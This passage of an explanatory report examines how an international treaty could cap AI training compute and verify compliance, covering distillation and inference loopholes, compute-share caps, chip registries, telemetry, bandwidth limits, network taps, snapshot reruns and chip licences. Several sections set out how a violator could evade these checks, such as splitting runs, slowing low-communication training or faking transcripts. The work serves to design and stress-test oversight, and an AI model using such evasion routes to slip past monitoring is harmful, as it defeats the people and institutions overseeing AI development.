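| The student's own training | 3.3 × 10^23 | Allowed |
| The above, plus generating the text | 6.6 × 10^23 | Allowed |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.7 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

In this example the teacher is legal, and the student is weaker than if the whole 10^24 FLOP had been used to train it according to the Chinchilla formula, unless the teacher's text is better than ordinary data. The danger is greater when the teacher is illegal or is one of the larger models from before the treaty. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases. Regulators learn of it only if they check for unreleased models.

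They propose two remedies. The rules could cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's size. Or the threshold could be about 10 times lower for any model that reuses an earlier one, which would be 10^23 FLOP in this example. The factor of 10 is a rough judgement. Among the cases that Pistillo and Villalobos list, the best distilled models in one set of experiments needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, a factor of 2.5. Another model took 50 times less compute than its teacher. Some of the other cases compare model size rather than compute, and a smaller student doesn't necessarily perform as well as its teacher.

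The first remedy is stricter than it looks. If existing large models stay in legal use, as in MIRI's agreement, anyone could use them as teachers. Under a treaty that bans models instead of regulating them, the rule would then prohibit every resulting student model. Inspectors would also have to find out where a developer's data came from, which chip records can't show if someone else generated the text.

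The broadest proposed rule would count every computation in a model's causal history. This includes the computation behind any earlier model the developer started from, any model that wrote some of the training data, and whatever went into those models in turn. The rule closes the teacher loophole and stops developers from evading the limit by training a model in several smaller stages. Applied literally, though, the total would be almost impossible to calculate, because any recent collection of web pages contains chatbot text and no developer could trace the computation behind each sentence. The proposal therefore has a safe harbour. Developers who start from random numbers and use only data that provably existed before September 2021 don't have to trace anything further. Other developers would have to document their sources or forgo much of the text written since.

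A total of this kind also can't be compared directly with the computation a developer's chips performed. If one teacher has 20 students, its 10^24 FLOP counts toward all 20 totals, but the chips performed it only once. Inspectors would need to record both the total for each model's full history and the new computation in each run.

Developers can also enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found estimated compute savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method. A cumulative rule counts the compute used to train the original model but doesn't adjust for this saving, so they suggest a threshold about half as high for enlarged models, or a fifth as high to be cautious. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, those thresholds would be 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

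A compute limit can miss a training run that is split into parts. A developer could stop training before the limit, save the model and continue later under another name or with another cloud company. The total compute is the same, but it appears as several small jobs. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this. Detection would help only where the providers cooperate.

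### What is one operation?

Read strictly, a limit set in FLOP counts only operations on floating-point numbers, so it would miss a model that a developer managed to train with integers. The American order avoided this gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

An inspector also needs to know a run's numerical precision to estimate its compute. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would underestimate an 8-bit run by half, if utilisation was the same. Each 8-bit operation may contribute a little less to training than a 16-bit one, so the causal-history proposal would convert all operations to "standard" FLOP. An 8-bit multiplication would count as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 4-bit one as 0.7. These weights are negotiable and should be based on experiments that compare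 the same training run in different formats.

### Compute spent after training

A developer can also give a model more compute each time someone uses it. The model might write a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best answer. This can raise performance after inspectors have approved the model, without adding to its training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, but not in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training. The coding exception is especially troublesome because treaty drafters worry about AI that can write better AI.

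One way to account for extra inference compute is to convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and then run with 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A treaty body couldn't apply this in advance, because the total would depend on how people later used the model. It would have to monitor inference as well, or assume the heaviest use that a developer could afford.

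Every request to such a system costs far more, and Pistillo and Villalobos think this may deter developers from using the method to get under a threshold. Their argument is more convincing for a company with millions of customers than for a government that wants answers to a few hard military or scientific problems.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds to work well. Her examples include the techniques above, which can make a model much more capable while adding little or nothing to its total training compute. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued that a threshold encourages companies to get their models under it, which may not make the models any safer.

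Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends the threshold as a more modest tool, used to choose which models to test for abilities such as helping to build biological weapons. It argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these had consistently been the leading language models, even though smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. If tests found nothing dangerous at one level, regulators could raise the threshold. Without a threshold, they would have to examine far more companies, including many start-ups.

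This is a good defence of a reporting threshold, but it only partly supports a treaty ban, because a ban would stop harmless models above the threshold instead of just sending them for tests. Allowing a dangerous model below the threshold would be a worse mistake, and the treaty body might have no second test to catch it. Transformer itself rejects compute as the sole criterion for whether a company may deploy a model.

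MIRI accepts most of Hooker's premises, and cites her on several, but treats the uncertainty as a reason to set a low compute limit. A low limit leaves a larger margin for error, though algorithmic progress gradually reduces it.

### Restricting research

MIRI therefore proposes that governments restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. In runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only methods from before the agreement. Inspectors would work from a "whitelist" of these methods and flag anything newer as a violation. MIRI calls this a gamble that old methods and data are not enough to train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, and that illicit research will not make it possible with 10^22.

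The effect could be large if the restrictions worked. If they slowed the yearly drop in the compute needed for a given capability from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a requirement of 10^24 FLOP would take more than 11 years to fall to 10^22, instead of about four.

Rules that limit training to a list of permitted algorithms would be hard to make work. Inspectors would need access to the training code, and the skill to tell a new algorithm from an old one with different settings. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so they would have to disclose these for the list or stop using them. The rules would also have to cover data, because better data has much the same effect as a better algorithm.

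A whitelist covers only monitored runs, and much research uses too little compute to be monitored. With 10^22 FLOP, a developer can train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, which is large enough to test many new ideas. A thousand experiments of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would use as much compute as nine runs at the treaty ceiling, and none of them would need a declaration. To stop this research, governments would have to monitor laboratories and researchers as well as chips. MIRI acknowledges that this would be even harder if AI systems that can do AI research were widely available, since a violator would then need fewer people who might disclose the work.

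Another option is to measure progress directly. TheZvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and proposed this as a measure for slowing development. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, so the 10^24 FLOP model's predicted loss of 1.9597 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.1. Perplexity falls whether a developer uses more compute or a better algorithm, so it would reveal some of the progress that a FLOP count misses. Companies would have to measure it on the same text to make their results comparable, and a pretraining figure would not measure later gains from reinforcement learning.

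### Limiting the share of compute used for research

In the same month, Larsen and Dean (2026), researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to slow algorithmic progress by restricting the share of a company's compute that goes to "capabilities" work. That work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using existing models to help with either. The limit would therefore cover the thousand small experiments that a ceiling on each model would miss.

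In their example, a company reduces this share from 66% to 20% of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. It also gives more compute to safety research and to systems that look for misuse. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call this estimate rough, doubt that a year would be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

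Capping the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research doesn't cap the amount. If a company cut that share from 66% to 15% and then acquired 4.4 times as many chips, it would have as much compute for that research as before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute that a company uses for internal research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, favours a conditional version, in which companies would move resources away from risky automated research only after that research had passed a set threshold.

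Dean and Larsen explain how a company could show that it was complying. It would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the person or program that started it, and the data and code involved. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

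The random sample would be effective against large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to capabilities projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would fall to 45% per disclosure, though the chance of catching at least one would rise over a year of fortnightly samples. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a capabilities project on sight, which is doubtful. Dean and Larsen say the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They are particularly worried about misclassified work and research on outside compute, since both can happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive.

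They concede that the basic procedure wouldn't work if companies were under pressure to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. This is their own estimate for a proposed system, and it needs testing against people who are trying to beat it. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. Auditing with that error could still confirm a cut from 66%, but it couldn't enforce a precise limit.

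The method needs far more access than counting operations does. An auditor would see what each job was for. Companies would resist showing that to outsiders even within one country, and rival governments would have stronger reasons to refuse. The method would also fail if a company did the forbidden work on chips that weren't in the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sees this as the basic way to cheat on nearly any restriction on AI research, including those that don't mention compute.

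## How could inspectors tell what declared chips are doing?

A log of chip activity helps a treaty body only if inspectors can check that it is true and complete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this job into four tasks: confirming that a developer did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large cluster of undeclared chips. A violator will cheat in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of detecting that kind of cheating.

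All of these tasks except the search for undeclared clusters concern chips that inspectors already know about. Suppose a company has a data centre with 10,000 H100s and wants to use 1,000 of them for the 29-day run in the worked example. That run takes 10^24 FLOP, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. The company says that the other 9,000 chips will run finished models for customers. If it used them for training instead, they could perform another 9 × 10^24 FLOP in those 29 days.

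### Registration and approval

The company first reports its chips to the treaty body. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of every data-centre AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory. Owners would have to report any chip they sold or that broke. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar database kept by an international body, with international approval required for training runs above a certain number of FLOP.

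Inspectors then visit to count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately, because it takes physical access rather than new technology. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check the building during construction for hidden rooms that could hold more chips.

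On later visits, inspectors could pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the directory. If 500 of the 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). If only 16 were missing, the chance would be 9%. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, so inspectors enforcing it would have to check almost every chip or rely on the cameras.

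The company would also need approval for its training run. It would submit the planned number of parameters and tokens, the chips it will use and the dates, and the treaty body would check that the two formulas for training compute agree. The company wouldn't have to reveal its code or data at this point. Instead, it could submit a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Inspectors can't work out the contents from the hash, but if the company later shows them the file, they can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

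Shavit suggests recording hashes of the training settings and data on the chips before the run starts. This would make it much harder for a developer to fake the training history afterwards, though it is harder to do if the model generates its training data during the run.

### Accounting for chip-hours

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists three ways to check whether running chips are doing forbidden training: data centres can log what their chips do, inspectors can rerun some of that work on hardware that both sides trust, or inspectors can classify the work from outside measurements such as power use.

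These methods all contribute to what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, inspectors check the entries, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. If the register covers nearly everything the chips did, it can support the claim that no significant forbidden work took place in that building, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that this doesn't extend to other buildings.

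The lower the treaty's ceiling, the more complete the register has to be. The table shows how much unexplained time the 10,000-chip data centre would need for a run at each ceiling, at 40% utilisation.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed | Share of the data centre's time over 30 days | Share over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | 10% | 0.8% |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 97% | 8% |
| 10^26 | 70 million | more than all of it | 80% |
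| 10^27 | 700 million | more than all of it | more than all of it |

Under the lowest ceiling, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a slow, hidden run. Methods that observe chips from outside are probably not that precise. Baker and colleagues recommend them for cases where a small fraction of undeclared compute would not matter much. Their study also covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, already four times the lowest ceiling.

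Inspectors could measure total activity by attaching sensors to the chips or server racks. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings doesn't match the declared jobs. To recognise any of these signs, inspectors need to know how efficiently the declared job could have run, and working this out is an unsolved problem. If the company can achieve 50% utilisation on its declared run but persuades inspectors that 30% is normal, it will finish about 16 days earlier than they expect. The same 1,000 chips could perform about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP of other training in that time.

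### Classifying work from telemetry

Telemetry means routine measurements of a machine, such as its power use, temperature and network traffic. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns in these measurements, so a program could learn to distinguish training from inference without seeing any code or data. This method would suit the 9,000 chips in the example, since inspectors mainly want to know whether those chips are training anything.

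The owner might try to disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar data would be enough against a government determined to cheat. They think classification would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record measurements from jobs whose contents they knew and use them as examples.

The categories are also too broad for some rules. Baker and colleagues think telemetry could distinguish AI development from deployment, but not a permitted type of development from a forbidden one. Shavit notes that companies use the same chips for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training. Common sense would help in extreme cases, and Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion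 dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. Classification is therefore more useful for deciding which chips to inspect closely than for proving that a company complied.

### Limiting network bandwidth

A treaty could make training impractical on most chips instead of relying on inspectors to recognise it. Developers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on different data. At every step, each copy computes how its parameters should change, and the copies exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, so that they all remain identical. In inference, each copy answers questions independently, so the copies don't need to exchange anything.

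A treaty could therefore let chips communicate freely within small groups but hardly at all between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, each with enough outside bandwidth to send text but not gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference in network traffic between training and answering questions for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients for one training step take up about 1.3 terabytes. If each group of chips sends that much and receives the same amount every ten seconds, its traffic is roughly 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model, at 10,000 tokens per chip per second, needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second.

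In July 2026 they published a small test of the idea, which Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised. They used two servers, or nodes, each with two A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. They trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both nodes, then ran already trained models to generate text, images and video. The main results were as follows.

| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
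|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Low-communication training | Almost none between bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| **Proposed limit** | **1 MB/s** |

In the first comparison, training used about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. Image generation came much closer to the proposed limit, even with only one request every two seconds. Video needed less bandwidth because each clip took so long to generate. A busier image service might exceed 1 MB/s, and the 72-chip group in the DeepSeek estimate would exceed it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their threshold is specific to their models and cluster. A treaty would therefore have to set limits according to the size and purpose of each group of chips.

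Loading a finished model onto the chips also briefly exceeded the limit. A treaty could allow occasional bursts, but a violator might exploit that exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that an owner could load the model onto a server that inspectors trust, which would check it before sending it to the chips.

#### Did the limit stop low-communication training?

To imitate a violator, they used DiLoCo, a training method in which each node runs many steps separately before exchanging results. Exchanging results every 500 steps cut total traffic between the nodes from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their alarm still detected the run, because each exchange caused a burst of traffic at least 150 times as fast as the proposed limit.

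They don't report a low-communication run with the limit enforced, though. At 1 MB/s, 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send, so a patient violator could slow the exchanges and finish perhaps a day late. The prototype also has an alarm for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, and staying below that would stretch the transfers to about 50 hours. The limit worked as an alarm against an obvious attempt, but it probably would not have stopped this small run.

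Larger models would be harder to train this way. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange for the 91-billion-parameter model would be 182 GB and take two days at 1 MB/s. A month-long run would allow about 14 exchanges, or more if the developer compressed the data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say it is unknown whether anyone could train a dangerous model with much less communication than DiLoCo used in their test, and they expect such methods to improve.

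A bandwidth limit also doesn't restrict training within a group of chips. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval, in just over two days, and 10^24 FLOP in about 228 days. They would need more than 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so this is much less of a problem under the highest ceilings.

Reinforcement learning depends less on communication between machines than pretraining does, so a bandwidth limit would restrict it less. The same is true of fine-tuning methods that change only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

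#### What four chips cannot show

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used models that fit on one or two chips, whereas production systems spread a model over dozens of chips or more and divide the work in several ways at once. The connections inside their test nodes were also about 20 times slower than in a typical training cluster. They did not test scientific computing or the many experiments that AI companies run alongside their main training. They chose and controlled all of the work, so the test gives little indication of how often the alarm would go off in a busy commercial data centre.

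Their monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, while a gradient exchange can finish in milliseconds. A violator could fit short bursts between readings until the hourly alarm went off. An enforced limit would avoid this problem, but the monitoring software in the test ran on the machines it was monitoring. A dishonest owner could change the numbers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". Their experiment supports the premise that inference needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training, but it doesn't show that a limit would work against a government trying to evade it.

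### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies the data that passes between machines, so inspectors can examine the content of the traffic as well as the amount. For inference, the tap could record a sample of the questions that reach a server and the answers that leave it. A separate, trusted cluster would later run the declared model on the same questions. If its answers didn't match the recorded ones, the server was probably running a different model or had done some other work and sent fake answers.

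For training, inspectors would compare the recorded traffic between chips with the traffic the declared run should have produced. Baker and colleagues think taps could show both that the declared work was genuine and that the same cluster did no major undeclared work.

Shavit notes that even two repetitions of the same training steps gradually diverge because of small variations in the hardware. Inspectors who check training by recomputing it therefore have to accept small differences, and a violator could try to hide changes within that margin. Baker and colleagues list controlling such variation in inference among the technical details that a verification system has to get right.

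The position of the tap also matters. To capture all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware, which is proprietary and sometimes part of the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips, such as between server racks, would be easier to install but would miss traffic within a rack. They might be enough to check customer requests, but a small training run inside one rack could go undetected. Inspectors would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

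The owner needs to know that the taps aren't being used to spy and can't be used to sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, physically scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and restrict what each device can transmit. Inspectors would need similar assurance that the owner hadn't altered the devices.

A working draft called *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Its system would fit existing data centres and control how information moves through the checking process. A related outline, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes how data would move from the developer's servers to a separate auditing environment, with network taps and software to detect evasion and leaks. The working draft leaves chip tracking out of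 scope, but its writer agreed in a discussion that the system needs trustworthy tracking, because a government could help a company hide an entire data centre.

### Saved snapshots and partial reruns

In Shavit's protocol, the chips keep evidence of training. A large model is usually too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of it. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would pause the work and copy this piece to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash of the copy and store the hash where inspectors could find it later. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

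The developer would keep a training transcript for every run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order that the model saw them, and full copies of the model from various points in training. An inspection would then have five steps:

1. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.
2. They collect the hashes from those chips and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
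3. The developer loads the transcript into a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world, which checks it against hashes that the developer filed earlier.
4. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats a short stretch of training and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It also compares the weights with the snapshot from the inspected chip.
5. If the transcript passes, the cluster calculates the run's total compute and reports whether it broke the limit.

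Inspectors don't have to see the weights or data directly. They repeat only part of the training, because a full rerun would take as much compute as the original.

#### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Shavit starts by choosing the probability of catching a run, *p*, and calculates how many chips inspectors have to sample. In a simplified form, the formula is:

chips per round = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (length of round / length of run)

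Here *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. It equals the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot. If each participating chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 95% (1 − e^−3).

A year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 32 of the 10,000 H100s in the example, so *q* is about 0.3%. This follows Shavit's assumption that the chips always run at full speed, which makes the run harder to find because fewer chips take part. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors would need to check about 63 chips every 30 days, or roughly 760 a year.

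These figures understate the work slightly. Snapshots from the legal part of a run don't show a violation, so Shavit guarantees the 90% chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. To catch a run by the time it reached 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to set the threshold at half that, which would double the sample to about 1,530 chips a year. They could also lower the threshold further and sample continuously to catch a run before it reached the treaty limit.

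The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The figures for the last three sizes are projections of what larger models would need.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
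| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the owner has too few chips to complete the run in a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they use a larger share of the chips. Inspectors would need twice as many samples to have a 99% chance of finding a run instead of 90%.

A violator gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips. Training on half as many chips takes twice as long, so inspectors have twice as many chances to find one of them. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to 100 times its original length would reduce the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

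Several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same training run, so inspectors might have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about ten times as many. The world probably now has more chips than Shavit assumed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

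#### Could a developer fake the evidence?

Shavit used 90% as a target when calculating sample sizes; it is not a success rate from a trial. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can learn the truth from every relevant snapshot. But a developer might write a false transcript that produces the same snapshot, perhaps making a forbidden run look like a short, legal one.

The reruns build on earlier research on proof of learning, which was meant to let developers prove they had trained a model. Other researchers later found ways to fake these proofs. A treaty would need a stronger version, because a violator would have the genuine transcript and might use more compute to fake one than the original run took. Shavit does not solve this problem.

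There are some partial defences. Rules could require every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that a developer couldn't present one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Recording hashes before training would also help. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so a developer would have to submit the transcript without knowing how they would check it.

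The firmware is also vulnerable, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors to spot the damage afterwards. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Other chips do work that inspectors can't yet reliably distinguish from training, and Shavit would let owners exempt some of these for now. If the company in the example exempted 5% of its chips, those 500 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days.

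### Chip licences and shutdown

Baker and colleagues list responses, in increasing order of severity, for cases where inspectors still can't account for some of the company's chip-hours. The treaty body could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular cluster, demand more intrusive checks there, demand a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties. It could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

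Chip licences are one way to enforce a pause. Each licence would be a message, digitally signed by the treaty body, that allowed a chip to run for a certain period or amount of use. The chip would then slow down or stop unless it received a new licence, so the treaty body could shut chips down by not renewing their licences. With weekly licences, 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP before they stopped. Owners could deliver the messages by hand, without connecting the chips to the internet.

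*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists licences and location checks among four mechanisms that could be part of an international agreement. Several servers around the world could check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds. Scher and Thiergart warn that this fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place. Licences also fail if an owner can alter the chip so that it no longer needs them.

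Such protections have been broken before. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device in 2020. In 2024, according to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but they can't correct flaws in the physical design this way, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

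A licence system would also give whoever controls it power over another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting each country issue its own licences while the treaty body watches. Under the second arrangement, inspectors would know which chips were active but couldn't turn them off.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor beside each AI chip. This processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it communicated with. In one version, a protective enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

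### Two designs for a complete system

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each designed to cover all four verification tasks so that the others suffice if one fails. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with partial reruns. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

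The main design in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) relies on a neutral data centre that rival states would build and secure together. Hardware in the developer's data centre would hash everything involved in its computations. The developer would later bring the original files to the neutral data centre, which would check them against the hashes, run the inspectors' secret tests and release only the results.

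The hashes could come from confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that runs an approved program on protected data and signs the result. They could also come from new verification hardware in the network equipment. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer had no other network equipment through which data could pass unrecorded.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
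|---|---|---|
| Evidence from hardware | Chip security features, network taps and sensors | Confidential computing or new network hardware, possibly both |
| Where inspectors check it | On protected chips, or in trusted clusters on or off site | Mainly in a neutral data centre |
| Role of staff | Three of the six layers | A quick addition, less suited to carrying an agreement alone |
| Intended scale | Thousands of chips over several months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
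| Main requirement | Progress on the listed technical problems | A few years of serious effort and political support |

The designs have a lot in common. Baker and colleagues also use trusted clusters, where the inspecting side provides the chips and the developer's side controls what information leaves. Miles Brundage is an author of both studies, so their findings aren't fully independent.

Baker et al. and Harack et al. disagree most about how far inspectors can rely on staff to report violations. Baker et al. point out that large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Evading the technical checks might require still more people to alter chips or fake records. But a run on 1,000 chips could need a much smaller team than GPT-4 needed, and a government could choose its members for their loyalty.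 Baker et al. also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed. Harack et al. consider staff reports too unreliable to be the main support for an agreement.

The six layers could fail together, because a small, loyal team might defeat all three staff-based layers and all the technical layers depend on knowing which chips exist. If the layers failed independently, all six would miss a violation less than 2% of the time (0.5^6), even if each had only a 50% chance of catching it. Because they may not fail independently, the number of layers is a poorer guide to the system's strength than Baker and colleagues' warning about its weakest task.

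Harack and colleagues' assumptions better suit a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP. They plan for training spread over many small data centres and for algorithms that need less and less compute. But their network hardware would have to record all relevant traffic at each data centre, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive this would be.

### What has been built and what is still a proposal?

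By July 2026, engineers had built prototypes of some of the simpler parts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite physical network taps from the groups Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026). Amodo also built a bandwidth limiter that uses a separate network processor, which should be harder for the owner to manipulate than software on the monitored machine.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that chips already on the market can prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. With confidential computing, they can also prove which code they are running. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute used this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information.

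| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Ordinary equipment; many data centres already have cameras | An agreement that gives foreign inspectors access |
| Telemetry | Sensors and early research on classification | A classifier that withstands deliberate deception |
| Bandwidth limits | Software tested on four A100s; Amodo's hardware prototype | A secure system tested in a large data centre |
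| Network taps | Prototypes from Ulyssean and Amodo | Taps that can see all traffic between chips |
| Snapshots and reruns | Academic methods with known weaknesses | Secure logging firmware and a reliable test for false transcripts |
| Confidential computing | Commercial chips and small pilots | Protection against a government that physically controls the chips |
| Chip licences | A limited precedent in Nvidia's firmware limits on cryptocurrency mining | Tamper-proof licences that rival states trust |
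| Neutral data centre | A design | A building that both sides have inspected and accepted |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think new devices outside the chips might take only months to design and deploy, whereas new on-chip features would take several years to reach a large share of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

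A treaty that started in late 2026 would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, cameras and interviews. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter the building, examine the code and question the engineers can work with less reliable sensors, but governments would have to accept much more intrusive inspections.

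## How would undeclared chips be found?

Monitoring inside a data centre covers only the chips on the inspectors' list, and a government that meant to cheat would do its forbidden training run on chips that weren't on it. Koopmanschap and Barten give a treaty body three tasks: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners never declared. Most chips would enter the system through declarations when a country joined, so the search would be for chips missing from those declarations.

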